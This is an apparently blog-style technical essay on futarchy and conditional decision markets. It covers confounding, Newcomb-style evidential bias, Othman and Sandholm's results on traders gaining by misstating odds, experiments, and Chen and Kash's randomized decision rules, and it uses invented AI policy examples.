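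When the date of a decision is uncertain, Hanson would split it into many decisions. Just before each moment when the decision maker might act, a new market would open with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. A bet on coin B would count only if the organiser flipped it immediately, so it would be worth 59 cents, and a bet on coin A would be worth 60. If waiting is free and the truth about B will come out eventually, waiting is worth 0.59 × 100 + 0.41 × 60 = 83.6 cents, so traders would correctly advise the organiser to wait.

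This solves the example if the decision maker can wait. A government could hold a market each month on whether to pause AI training now, rule out a pause, or decide next month. Disasters during that month would have to count against waiting, or delay would look too safe. If everyone expected the government to wait, bets on the other two options would almost certainly be void, so traders would have little reason to get those prices right. An emergency is harder because the government may have to act on the prices it has, which traders set while they still expected more news.

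### When an option is about to win

A commenter on Dynomight's post defended futarchy without changing its rules, but accepted that unlikely options can trade far above their worth. He gave the example of a market on treatments for a cancer patient, where one option is to cut off the left leg. There is a 1% chance that upcoming tests will show this to be the best treatment, and otherwise it is a terrible idea. As long as the option can't win before the tests, traders can safely bid up its price, because they will get their money back unless the results favour it.

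But if the price rose so high that surgeons were about to operate without the tests, holders of the contract would expect to lose, so they would sell and the price would drop. The commenter concluded that nobody should push an option into the lead unless she thinks it deserves to lead, and that inflated prices on losing options needn't lead to a bad choice.

In his test case, a trader accidentally bids the 40% coin up from 40 to 51 cents five minutes before the market closes. She should sell, because she raised the price herself, so a price above 50 isn't evidence that somebody has found the coin to be good. The same argument explains why an early trader shouldn't bid more than 50 cents on the grounds that approval would be good news. If everyone did that, the coin would win approval without anyone having learned anything, and approval would no longer be good news.

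For Bailey's two coins the argument gives the right result at the close, though coin B can lead for weeks before the reveal. Dynomight concedes that a trader who knows she is the last to bid should bid what she believes, but worries that everyone would then wait for the final seconds. (The last trader may also have other ways to profit from a change in the choice.)

The argument fails with the daily draw, because inflated prices fade near a decision only if traders can tell that it is near. A trader who pushes coin B into the lead at 70 cents risks an immediate flip, in which she would lose 11 cents on average. But if the reveal comes first, she makes 30 cents when the news is good and gets her money back when it is bad. The flip and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so she expects to gain 0.5 × (0.59 × 30) − 0.5 × 11, or about 3 cents. She is therefore willing to push the worse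 coin into the lead, even though the organiser might flip it the same day.

### The choice that would be the best news

Oesterheld claimed in 2017, well before the coins, that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which means choosing whichever option would be the best news. Causal decision theory recommends the option that would do the most to bring about a good outcome. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. Under evidential decision theory, the player should take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find $1 million in it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice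 can't change what is already in the closed box.

If conditional markets made the choice, contracts on the player's winnings would trade near $1 million for taking only the closed box and near $1,000 for taking both, so the max rule would select the closed box alone. This would happen even if every trader believed in causal decision theory, because traders earn money by predicting what the boxes contain when the market makes a given choice. No contract pays for knowing what the boxes would have contained otherwise.

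Governments don't normally face predictors like this, but people do forecast their decisions. Suppose AI companies can tell when a market is going to approve a pause, and they secretly rush through dangerous training runs beforehand. The price of a disaster in the pause arm will include the harm from the rush, even though the rush is over when the market closes and rejecting the pause can't undo it. An evidential decision maker would reject the pause, while a causal one would ignore the past rush and approve it. But companies that foresaw the approval would keep rushing. It isn't obvious that the causal decision maker does better in the long run, which is one reason philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

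Hanson replied to the general claim by saying that prices converge to whichever conditional probability wins bets, and that decision makers should use the same one. When Dynomight asked whether he meant that prices converge to P(Y | do(A)), Hanson took no position on which kind of probability a decision requires, and insisted only that traders and decision makers should use the same kind. But traders cannot choose the kind, because the exchange pays them according to what happens after a policy is chosen, whatever led to that choice. Hanson's advice about timing is a better defence, because it narrows the difference between P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) in ordinary cases.

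*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* (EDT stands for evidential decision theory) replies that the decision maker can eliminate the difference between conditional prices and causal effects by sometimes choosing at random. It concludes that real markets already get part of this benefit because people sometimes act unpredictably, so conditional prices reflect at least part of a decision's causal effect. The post imagines that Tim Cook, as head of Apple, hires an awful designer. If he always reversed any decision that lowered the share price, traders would have no reason to sell. But they know that he may ignore them, so the price falls a little. The post also estimates that when Donald Trump announced tariffs, markets moved only about 10% as far as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay.

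Randomising some decisions may remove only a small part of the bias. In Bailey's market, suppose the organiser ignores the prices one time in five and instead picks between coins A and B at random, with equal odds. The organiser then flips the wrong coin in 10% of cases, and Hanson's formula gives a price of 93 cents for coin B. This is only 7 cents below the $1 price without randomisation, while the unbiased price is 59 cents.

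The benefit also disappears if decision makers ignore the market for reasons related to the outcome. If a government normally follows the prices but overrides them after an alarming incident, traders can't predict its decisions, but its pauses still happen mostly in dangerous worlds. The tariff example has the same weakness, because a president who keeps a tariff despite unfavorable market prices may know something about the negotiations that traders don't. The example also uses ordinary share prices, which combine the effect of a policy with the chance that it lasts. Two conditional prices would separate them.

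### A bias from inside the market

With the coins, the bias arises only if there is some outside event, such as a scan or a reveal. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that traders' beliefs about each other can produce the bias on their own. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare, but traders think a market would approve such a waste only if its participants were confident about the economy, so approval would be a sign of good times.

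Write A for approval, G for good times, W_G and W_B for welfare without the statue in good and bad times, and E(effect | A) for the average effect of the statue when the market approves it. The difference between the two conditional prices is

E(W | A) − E(W | not A) = (W_G − W_B) × [P(G | A) − P(G | not A)] + E(effect | A)

Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, both are equally likely, and the statue always lowers welfare by 2. If the market approves the statue in 70% of good times and 30% of bad times, welfare averages 83 with approval and 65 without. The statue appears to add 18 points because approval is more common in good times, which accounts for a 20-point difference, while the statue itself subtracts 2.

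With the settings in the post's graph, the market approves the bull whenever good times have more than a 26.6% chance, although the bull never does any good. The bias can also make the market reject a useful policy. In another example, a bailout would help on average unless the chance of good times was above 80%, but traders take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis, so the market approves it over a much narrower range of probabilities. A pause in AI training resembles the bailout. If traders think that a market would approve a pause only when some of them have seen signs of danger, the forecast conditional on a pause will look bad even if pausing helps.

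According to the post, such beliefs can sustain themselves. If traders associate bulls with good times, they raise the price conditional on approval, which makes approval more likely. If they associate bulls with desperation, they lower that price and make approval less likely. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which people coordinate on a belief only because others hold it. The post adds that the belief is useful to well-informed traders, because someone who knows that times will be bad can put her money into the arm that is likely to count, instead of dividing it between two arms and getting half of it back unused.

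The formula is correct, but it takes the 70% and 30% as given. The post doesn't show that profit-seeking traders would produce them, and in some cases they wouldn't. If nobody has private information about the economy, approval can't be a sign of anything. The statue contract is then worth 73 with approval and 75 without. Suppose superstitious traders keep the price conditional on rejection at 65. Another trader can profit by buying those contracts until the price passes 73, because the market then rejects the statue and the contracts pay 75 on average.

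Private information makes this riskier. If others may know that times are good and bid up the approval arm, the bull is more likely to lose when times are bad. Our trader's bets would then tend to count when they pay only 50. She could stay out for fear of better-informed traders, which would leave the bull ahead. This supports the post's claim that the bias is worst when knowledge is scattered, which is when a market would be most useful for combining it.

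Even then, the belief has to hold up once traders learn from the prices. When well-informed buyers push the approval price to 98, everyone can see that times are good and that a contract paying 100 without the statue is selling for 65. Holders of approval contracts might bid again to keep their bets in force, and the decision would then depend on money rather than forecasts. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post about organisations that use futarchy to manage a tradable token, treats the price comparison as reliable only if prices track a proposal's causal effect and not strategic behaviour around the decision rule. The model shows that traders can create selection without outside help, but it doesn't establish the post's stronger claim that this would be the normal result.

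The post's one piece of evidence from a real company comes from Ford, where employees in the mid-2000s bet on whether new car features would interest customers if Ford tested them in market research. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that low and intermediate prices were much too optimistic. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level of interest. Selection may explain this, according to the post, because employees may have assumed that any feature Ford chose to test had some promise.

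That explanation doesn't fit the data well. Selection makes a conditional price a poor guide to the features a company doesn't test, but the price should still be accurate for those it does. If employees had correctly judged what a decision to test revealed, the tested features would have done as well as their prices implied. Ford also told the researchers that it never tested some features with customers, and that it may have cancelled the bets on them rather than settling them at zero. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore come from counting cancelled bets as failures.

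## How traders can gain by misstating the odds

Confounding misleads a decision maker even when every trader bets honestly. When prices determine the choice, traders may also have a reason to bet dishonestly. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010) analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. Their model has no hidden cause that affects both the choice and the outcome, so an option's chance of success is the same whether the market selects it or somebody imposes it. The problem arises because the forecasts determine which option the decision maker tries, and nobody can check the forecasts for the options not tried.

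### One expert and a fixed rule

A decision maker has several options, each of which will either succeed or fail. An expert knows every option's chance of success and reports a figure for each. The decision maker follows a deterministic decision rule, meaning that the same report always leads to the same choice. After seeing whether the chosen option succeeds, the decision maker pays the expert by a formula announced beforehand. The expert cares only about her expected payment. (Traders who want a particular policy for other reasons are a separate difficulty.)

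Othman and Sandholm prove that no payment formula is strictly proper in this setting, meaning that under any formula, some false report pays at least as well as the truth. To see why, suppose there are two options and the expert can report only 20%, 50% or 80% for each. She has nine possible reports, but only six combinations of a chosen option and a forecast for that option. At least two of the nine reports must therefore share both. Call them P and Q. They differ only about the option that the decision maker won't try.

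Write V(P, Q) for the expected payment of an expert who believes P and reports Q. Both reports lead to the same option, and P and Q agree about its chance of success, so what she believes about the other option can't affect what she expects to earn:

V(P, P) = V(Q, P) and V(P, Q) = V(Q, Q)

A strictly proper formula would need V(P, P) > V(P, Q) and V(Q, Q) > V(Q, P). Combining these gives

V(P, P) > V(P, Q) = V(Q, Q) > V(Q, P) = V(P, P)

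which is impossible. More options or a finer scale only add more pairs like P and Q.

This lie does no harm in itself. Under the max rule, an expert who reports chances of 80% and 20% when the true chances are 80% and 50% doesn't change which option is chosen or how much the expert is paid. Othman and Sandholm therefore use a weaker standard. A payment formula is quasi-strictly proper if it strictly rewards honesty about the options that the decision maker may take and offers no gain from lying about the rest. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) adjusts the original definition to allow for ties. Many familiar formulas do not meet this weaker standard.

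### When the worse option is easier to forecast

In Othman and Sandholm's Example 1, the options have success chances of 50% and 25%. The expert receives 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she reports honestly, the max rule selects the 50% option, and she gets 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70, whether or not that option succeeds.

She can do better by claiming that the 50% option has only a 10% chance, while telling the truth about the other. The max rule then selects the 25% option, and she can expect

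0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) ≈ 0.76

The trader loses nothing on her false forecast, because nobody tries that option. She gains because an option that will probably fail is easier to forecast than one that could go either way. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes this as an incentive to steer the decision maker towards more predictable actions.

Every symmetric scoring rule has this flaw. A rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that a forecast of 25% for an option that succeeds earns as much as a forecast of 75% for one that fails. If h(p) is what an honest expert expects to earn when the chosen option has a chance p of success, then symmetry means that h(p) = h(1 − p).

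Suppose an expert knows that an option's chance is either 25% or 75%, each equally likely. If she finds out which, she expects h(0.25) or h(0.75), which are equal. If she doesn't, she reports 50% and expects h(0.5). A strictly proper rule for ordinary forecasts must pay more on average to the expert who knows more, so h(0.5) is less than h(0.25). The same argument works for any p other than 50%. An expert who has to choose between a 50% option and a worse one therefore always expects to earn more from the worse one. Under the quadratic rule, she expects 0.75 from the 50% option and 0.8125 from the 25% option. Othman and Sandholm found that the asymmetric rules already in the literature failed too.

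The flaw matters less when all the options will probably succeed. Suppose success means avoiding an AI disaster, and a lone expert is comparing a policy with a 91% chance of success to one with an 84% chance. The safer policy is also more predictable, so the quadratic rule pays her more for it on average (0.918 versus 0.866). If a government instead defined success as getting a rival to sign a treaty, both chances could easily be below 50%, and the same rule would then pay her more for the worse policy.

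Othman and Sandholm give a formula that works for one expert whatever the chances are. If she reports r for the chosen option, she receives f(r) if it succeeds and g(r) if it fails, where

f(r) = 1 − (1 − r)² and g(r) = −r²

If the true chance is p, her expected payment is

p × f(r) + (1 − p) × g(r) = 2pr − r² = p² − (p − r)²

The formula is the quadratic rule, except that the expert receives 1 less if the option fails. As under the quadratic rule, misstating the probability lowers her expected earnings by the square of the error. If she reports honestly, she expects to earn p², where p is the option's chance of success, so she earns the most when the decision maker takes the best option. In Example 1, she expects 0.25 from the 50% option and 0.0625 from the 25% option.

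The formula has to match the decision rule. Suppose a government will replace its current policy only if an alternative looks at least five percentage points better. The current policy has an 80% chance of success and the alternative 83%, so the government should keep the current policy. Under f and g, an expert who reports honestly earns 0.80² = 0.64. If she falsely puts the current policy at 77%, the government switches and she earns 0.83², or about 0.69.

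Chen and Kash show how to fix this by making the payment depend on which option the government takes. Each option gets a score that is a strictly convex (upward-curving) function of its chance of success. The government takes the option with the highest score, and an honest expert's expected payment equals that score. Here the current policy's score could be (p + 0.05)² and the alternative's p². The expert would then expect about 0.72 from honesty and still only 0.69 from the lie.

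### What changes when there are many traders

A market scoring rule deducts the score of the forecast that a trader replaced. In an ordinary prediction market, this deduction doesn't affect her incentives, because her report can't change it. In a decision market, her report can affect which option is chosen, and therefore which old forecast's score is deducted.

Suppose the market pays half of the scores given by f and g. (This is equivalent to a market maker that raises the price by one cent for each hundredth of a contract it sells.) A trader believes that option i has a chance q of success, and she moves its price from m to r. If the decision maker takes that option, her expected gain is

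½ × [(q − m)² − (q − r)²]

If the trader reports honestly, r equals q and she earns half the square of the old price's error. So she wants the decision maker to take the option whose old price was furthest from the truth, whereas a lone expert wants the decision maker to take the best option.

In Othman and Sandholm's Example 2, two options trade at 0.80 and 0.20, and a trader believes that the true chances are 0.80 and 0.75. If she reports what she believes, the max rule selects the first option. Its price was already right, so she earns nothing. If she instead pushes the second option to just above 0.80, the max rule selects that one, and she can expect

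½ × (0.55² − 0.05²) = 0.15

She risks nothing by doing this. Chen and Kash point out that her bets are void if other traders put the first option back in the lead.

### A choice between two AI safety rules

The same numbers could arise in an invented AI policy case, where a regulator will adopt one of two rules. One requires AI companies to let outside experts test their models before release, and the other requires them to get a licence for large training runs. Traders can buy contracts on success under each rule, where success means that no AI disaster happens by a fixed date. The regulator promises to adopt the rule whose contract has the higher closing price. The contracts trade at 80 cents for the testing rule and 20 cents for the licensing rule, and the market maker raises a contract's price by one cent for every 100 it sells.

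An analyst has studied licensing and correctly concluded that it has a 75% chance of success. Nobody else has done this research. If she buys until the price reaches 75 cents, the regulator adopts the testing rule, and she gets her money back but earns nothing for her research. If she keeps buying until the price is just above 80 cents, the regulator adopts the licensing rule. She then holds 6,000 contracts, which she bought for an average of 50 cents each, or $3,000 in total, and which have an expected value of $4,500.

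Most of the analyst's trade is honest, since the price was 55 cents too low and anyone who checked her work would agree that it should have gone up. She overpays only for the last 500 contracts, by a total of $12.50, and accepting that loss raises her profit from zero to $1,500. The regulator ends up with a 25% risk of disaster instead of 20%, even though the analyst has nothing against the testing rule.

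Now suppose everyone reads her research before the market closes and agrees with it. Another trader could sell licensing contracts until the price fell to 75 cents, but the regulator would then adopt the testing rule, and those sales would be void. The trader would gain nothing by correcting the price, so even a small fee or a few minutes' work would be enough to discourage it.

She wouldn't lose anything either, so a trader who cared about the policy might do it anyway. The analyst could then buy the price back up for another $12.50 to protect her $1,500.

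A trader who expects to be the last to trade can make a small profit, but only by leaving the licensing rule, which is the wrong one, priced above the testing rule. She would sell licensing down to its true value of 75 cents and push testing down to 74 cents. The regulator would still adopt the licensing rule, and she would expect to earn $12.50. If someone else had time to push the testing price back up to 80 cents, she would expect to lose $18.

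### Why a better pricing formula can't remove the problem

Othman and Sandholm prove that, under the max rule, every scoring rule has some prices and beliefs for which a trader gains by exaggerating the chances of a worse option.

The reason is easiest to see when the leading option's price, b, is correct and the other option trades at a lower price, a. Suppose a trader believes that the other option's true chance is q, slightly below b. Let L(r) be her expected loss from reporting r instead of q if the decision maker took that option. Strict properness means that L(q) is zero and L(r) is positive for every other r. She expects to gain L(a) − L(b) by pushing the price from a to just above b, and nothing by reporting q. If payments change smoothly with the forecast, L(b) shrinks to zero as q approaches b, but L(a) doesn't. So for some q below b, she expects to earn more by lying.

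The possible harm depends on the formula. With the market maker in the two-rule example, a trader can profit from exaggerating whenever the worse option's true chance of success is closer to the leading price than to its own old price. At prices of 80 and 20 cents, a trader who believes that licensing has only a 51% chance of success would still make about $60 by pushing it into the lead. The regulator could therefore lose almost 30 percentage points in the chance of success, or nearly half the gap between the prices.

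The logarithmic market maker, a popular design that Hanson invented, has no such limit. Moving an option from a to b earns a trader who believes q an expected

q × ln(b/a) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

As a gets closer to zero, the first term grows without limit, and so does the trader's gain. If an option has any chance of success, a low enough old price makes it profitable to push that option into the lead. For example, if an option trades at a tenth of a cent and its true chance of success is 20%, a trader can expect to profit by pushing it past an option with an 80% chance.

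Othman and Sandholm therefore looked for pricing rules that keep the damage small. A trader who exaggerates makes money only if the contracts are worth more than the average price she paid. Under two families of pricing rules, the market maker raises that average by selling few contracts while the price is low and many while it is high.

In the exponential family, the number of contracts sold for each one-cent rise in price is proportional to e^(kp), where p is the current price and k is a number that the sponsor chooses. The average price paid is always within 1/k of the final price. With k = 10, a trader can't profit by exaggerating the chances of an option that is ten points or more below the leader. In the power family, the number of contracts is proportional to p^k, and the average price paid is at least (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the final price. With k = 8, a trader can't profit by promoting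 an option whose chance of success is less than 90% of the leader's. A sponsor might prefer the exponential family when a loss of ten points matters equally whatever the best option's chance of success, and the power family when that chance is small.

Both kinds of protection make low prices unreliable. In the exponential family with k = 10, the market maker sells about 22,000 times as many contracts for each one-cent rise in price near $1 as near zero. If the sponsor's budget is fixed, a trader who finds that an option priced at 5 cents should be at 15 will earn almost nothing for correcting the price.

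These limits also apply only when a trader exaggerates an option's chances. A trader can instead understate the chances of the better option, as in an example from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues. A manager will hire whichever of two developers looks more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. She raises A to 70% and pushes B below 70%. The manager hires A, and the expert earns money for correcting A's price. She loses nothing by lying about B, because trades on B are void when B isn't hired.

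No pricing rule stops the expert from understating the better option's odds, because her mispriced trades are on the option that isn't chosen and are therefore cancelled. But this works only in the last few seconds, when nobody can trade after her. Before then, anyone who knows that B has an 80% chance can push B's price back up, get B hired, and profit at the expert's expense. Overstating the worse option's odds, however, can still work after a long period of trading by well-informed people.

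Chen and colleagues extend the impossibility from the max rule to every decision rule that sometimes gives an option no chance. The only rules left are those that choose at random and always give every option some chance. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites Othman and Sandholm's result as a reason it is hard to base real decisions on markets.

### Contracts without a refund

The refund lets traders lie about the rejected option without losing money. Othman and Sandholm considered two designs that remove the refund, but both fail for other reasons.

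One design uses joint contracts, each of which pays $1 if a particular option is taken and has a particular result. For the two AI rules, there would be four contracts, and their prices would add up to $1:

| Invented example | No disaster | Disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule adopted | 76 cents | 19 cents | 95 cents |
| Licensing rule adopted | 1 cent | 4 cents | 5 cents |

Dividing the price of each "no disaster" contract by its row's total gives the same 80% and 20% as before. But these prices also imply a forecast of the regulator's choice, and a trader can profit by making that forecast wrong. She can buy both licensing contracts for a total of 5 cents, and together they pay $1 if the regulator adopts the licensing rule, whether or not there is a disaster. To get the rule adopted, she only has to push the "licensing, no disaster" contract from 1 cent to about 17 cents.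 With the "licensing, disaster" contract still at 4 cents, the implied chance of avoiding disaster under licensing becomes 17/21, or 81%, which is higher than the other rule's 80%. She doesn't need to know anything about licensing, and the less likely a rule is to be chosen, the more she can make by getting it adopted.

Once honest traders are sure that the regulator will adopt the testing rule, the prices of both licensing contracts fall to zero. The regulator can then no longer calculate licensing's chance of success from those prices, because that would mean dividing zero by zero.

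The other design has a single contract that pays $1 if there is no disaster, whichever rule the regulator adopts. Suppose it trades at 80 cents because everyone expects the testing rule, and one trader knows that licensing would have a 90% chance of success. If she buys, the price goes up, but the regulator can't tell from a higher price which rule to choose. The regulator adopts the testing rule, and her contracts are worth 80 cents, no more than she paid. She therefore has no reason to trade, and the price doesn't reflect what she knows. If she could persuade the regulator in some other way, she could make money by buying contracts and then arguing for licensing, but she could also make money by selling contracts and then arguing for a dangerous rule.

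### Does anyone know that she is the last trader?

Othman and Sandholm analyze a trader whose forecast will be the final one. In a busy market, few traders can be sure theirs will be. Someone who exaggerates a week before the close has to guess what everyone else will do, so she can't use the calculations above to work out exactly what to expect.

There are two defences of their approach. First, later traders don't necessarily fix the price. In the two-rule example, the wrong price can survive any number of well-informed traders, because they have nothing to gain by correcting it. Second, the last trader is the easiest case for an ordinary prediction market. Chen and colleagues note that even in an ordinary market, someone who plans to trade several times may bluff, misleading the others and later profiting from their mistakes. But a person who trades once, or last, does best by telling the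 truth. In a decision market that uses the max rule, even that person can gain by misstating the odds.

Chen and Kash consider a trader who trusts the market, meaning that she believes the final prices will match her own beliefs whatever she reports. Since she expects her report to have no effect on the choice, any strictly proper scoring rule gives her a reason to be honest. So do formulas such as f and g, once the choice is settled. A sponsor who uses them therefore encourages honesty in traders who trust the market and, in many cases, in those who think they are the last to trade.

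However, this trust needs a basis. If everyone expects others to correct the price, each trader can leave it to someone else, and correcting it may earn nothing anyway. Trust is also less reasonable near the close, when a large trade may go uncorrected.

They also suggest that disagreement can move a price that would otherwise stay stuck. Suppose the options stand at 80 and 81 cents after someone has exaggerated, and a new trader believes their true chances are 79% and 74%. She has a reason to change at least one price whichever option she expects to win, unlike a trader who thinks the leader's price is exactly right.

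Her trade may still leave the worse option in the lead. With the same market maker as in the two-rule example, and if she is the last to trade, she earns only about 50 cents by setting honest prices of 79 and 74 cents. She can expect $24.50 if she sets the second option at its honest price of 74 cents and pushes the first below that, because the second option's old price was further from what she believes. Disagreement helps the decision maker mainly when someone else has time to respond, since the next trader can profit by raising the first option's price again.

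Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested how often people use these opportunities. They told workers on the online labour platform Mechanical Turk exactly how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, either 32 or 68. The workers then traded contracts on drawing a black ball. In one version, a computer drew from whichever urn had the higher final price, and bets on the other urn were void. In the comparison version, it drew from both urns, so nobody could gain by steering the choice.

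About 400 people took part in the first experiment, across four versions, and each traded alone with a market maker. When lying paid, the prices of the two urns were off by a total of about 33 points in the comparison version, and by almost 6 points more when prices determined the choice. Over all rounds, the worse urn finished with the higher price 22% of the time, compared with 17% in the comparison version. The effect is modest, given that lying earned about five times as much as honesty on average and the trading screen showed the expected payments.

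In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. The error in prices was an estimated 0.6 points lower when they determined the choice than when the computer chose at random. Teschner and colleagues conclude that adding another trader eliminates manipulation, but their data are too imprecise to show this. The standard error was 5 points, so an increase in error as large as the one in the first experiment is well within the margin of error.

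The people who lied in the first experiment mostly pushed down the price of the better urn. A second trader can profit by reversing that kind of lie, so theory also predicts less of it when people trade in pairs. The experiment provides little evidence about exaggeration of the worse option, which a second trader has less reason to undo. The participants also had only eight rounds and small stakes. Teschner and colleagues accept that people might learn to manipulate over a longer period or for more money, and that a few skilled traders would be enough to manipulate a market.

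*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) replaced human traders with simple programs that adjust their forecasts to earn more. Each program was shown a ball drawn from one of two urns, and the max rule determined which urn counted. In most runs, a program trading alone learned to report honest forecasts, although misreporting would have earned it more. In others, it learned to understate the chances of the urn it had no information about.

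When three programs traded in turn, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns and took most of the money. The other two corrected these overstatements, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as those in markets designed to reward honesty.

The final prices in these results are encouraging, but the programs learned by making small changes and keeping those that made money. A lie too small to change the choice only loses money, so a program that learns this way may never reach a lie large enough to be profitable. A person who understands the payment formula can choose a large enough lie from the start.

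Sponsors can make last-second lies riskier by closing the market at a random time. The American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes according to its prices at the end of each month, found in its first month that traders were moving prices just before the deadline. It switched to an unannounced closing time on the final day. A random close works best when other traders would profit by correcting the false price. It does less to deter the analyst in the two-rule example, who can leave her price in place for days.

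Markets on AI policy are probably closer to Othman and Sandholm's model than a busy election market is, because they have few traders, perhaps only one of whom has studied a particular licensing scheme. A regulator can at least watch for the pattern that exaggeration produces, in which the price of a neglected option rises a long way and stops just above the leader's. An honest discovery can produce the same pattern but seldom will, so the regulator has a reason to ask for the evidence before adopting the rule.

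## When random choice makes honesty pay

Under the max rule, nobody tests a forecast for an option the decision maker rejects. If the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, any forecast might be tested. Othman and Sandholm left open how to pay forecasters in that case. In 2011, Chen and Kash answered the question for a single expert and, with two colleagues, for markets. In a market, random choice rewards honesty only if the payments account for how likely each choice was.

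### One expert and a partly random choice

Chen and Kash's model has the same expert as Othman and Sandholm's, but the decision maker draws an option at random, with probabilities that a decision rule sets from the expert's report. The expert's payment can depend on her report, the option drawn, and whether that option succeeds.

Write p for the expert's beliefs and r for her report, so that pᵢ is the chance of success she believes option i has. Dᵢ(r) is the probability that the decision maker takes option i after report r. Her expected payment is

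V(p, r) = sum over all options of Dᵢ(r) × [pᵢ × (payment if i succeeds) + (1 − pᵢ) × (payment if i fails)]

For any fixed report, the choice probabilities and payments are also fixed, so V plotted against her beliefs is a straight line (or, with several options, a flat plane). Each possible report has its own line. If honesty is always at least as good as lying, an honest expert's V is the height of the highest line at her belief. The upper edge of all these lines is a convex curve, G, meaning it never bends downwards. Each report's line touches G at the belief that matches the report and never rises above it.

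This also works in reverse. A sponsor can start with any convex curve and pay the expert so that each report gives her the line that touches the curve at that report. If the curve has no straight stretches, each line touches it at only one point, and honesty is strictly best. Chen and Kash prove that every proper payment scheme has this form, including schemes for options with more than two possible outcomes:

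Sᵢₒ(r) = G(r) − G′(r) : r + G′ᵢₒ(r) / Dᵢ(r)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sᵢₒ(r) | The payment for report r if the decision maker takes option i and outcome o follows |
| G(r) | What an expert who believes r expects to earn by reporting it |
| G′ᵢₒ(r) | How steeply G rises with the probability of outcome o under option i |
| G′(r) : r | Every slope multiplied by the matching reported probability, all added together |
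| Dᵢ(r) | The probability that the decision maker takes option i |

If the curve has a corner at r, any line that touches the corner without crossing the curve works. If option i has no chance of being chosen, its slopes must be zero, and its payment in the formula can be any amount because it will never be made.

The slopes determine how strongly the expert's expected payment must respond to what she believes about an option. If the decision maker takes an option one time in ten, it produces a payment only one time in ten, so that payment must respond ten times as strongly. The formula therefore divides by Dᵢ(r). *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives the same result from a broader theorem about when people have reason to report truthfully.

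In one of Chen and Kash's examples, an option's probability is proportional to its forecast, and G is the sum of the squares of the forecast chances of success. Suppose the expert believes that two options have chances of 80% and 70%, and says so. The decision maker takes them with probabilities of 53% and 47%. The formula pays her

2 × (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.8² + 0.7²) = 1.87 after a success, and −(0.8² + 0.7²) = −1.13 after a failure

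whichever option comes up. On average she gets 1.13. If she misstates a chance, her expected payment falls by the square of the error, as it does under the quadratic rule. Reporting 75% for both options would cost her 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005.

### Which decision rules allow strict honesty

A decision rule has full support if it gives every option a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts. Chen and Kash show that full support guarantees that a strictly proper payment scheme exists for one expert. No slope has to be zero, so the sponsor can use any curve without straight stretches.

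They also identify a wide class of rules that have no such scheme. Under these rules, an option can have no chance of being chosen, and its forecast can then change without affecting any option's chance of being chosen. The max rule is one example, but some random rules also belong to this class. Suppose a government tosses a coin to choose between the two best of three AI policies. An expert who believes that the worst policy has a 20% chance of success can report 10% instead. The government still tosses the coin between the same two policies, and her expected payment is unchanged.

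A few rules without full support fall outside this class. The proportional rule gives no chance to an option with a forecast of exactly zero. An expert who thinks the option's true chance is 10% might report zero to keep it from being tested, but she would then expect 0.01 less than if she had been honest. If she believes the chance is zero and reports 10%, her report exposes the option to a test, and she again expects to lose 0.01. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that such exceptions are of little use, because wherever one of these rules gives an option no chance, a tiny change in the forecasts is enough to give every option some chance.

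### Randomness alone does not repair a market

A market pays a trader the score of her new forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced. Chen and Kash combined this with the proportional rule and the payments that work for one expert. Suppose the market's forecasts are 80% and 70%, and a trader agrees with both. She should leave them alone because she has no information to add, but she can gain by changing both to 75%.

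| Result | Score of 80% and 70% | Score of 75% and 75% | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen option succeeds | 1.87 | 1.875 | 0.005 |
| The chosen option fails | −1.13 | −1.125 | 0.005 |

Her gain is certain whichever option the decision maker takes and whatever later traders do. A lone expert with the same beliefs loses 0.005 on average by making the same false report.

The new forecasts no longer show which option is better, so the decision maker picks between them with equal odds. Another trader who knew the true chances would lose 0.005 by restoring the old forecasts. Chen and Kash prove that, with two options, a trader who agrees with the market and expects to trade last does best by replacing both forecasts with their average. If the average is already in place, she does best by leaving it there. Chen and Kash consider this worse in many ways than Othman and Sandholm's example,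 because here the right forecasts don't last even after the market has reached them.

The failure comes from deducting the score of the old forecasts. The formula divides by the choice probability that goes with the forecast it is scoring. With a lone expert, the decision maker takes the option with that same probability. In the market, the score of the old forecasts is calculated with choice probabilities of 53% and 47%, but after the trade the decision maker chooses with probabilities of 50% and 50%. The trader therefore lowers the expected deduction by changing the forecasts.

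Chen and Kash suggest that the sponsor could drop the deduction and pay traders the full score of their own forecasts. A trader who expects to be last would then do best by reporting honestly, but the sponsor would pay each trader 1.13 on average for repeating the same two numbers. To limit the cost, the sponsor could make this offer to one randomly selected trader each hour or each day.

### Dividing by the probability of the choice

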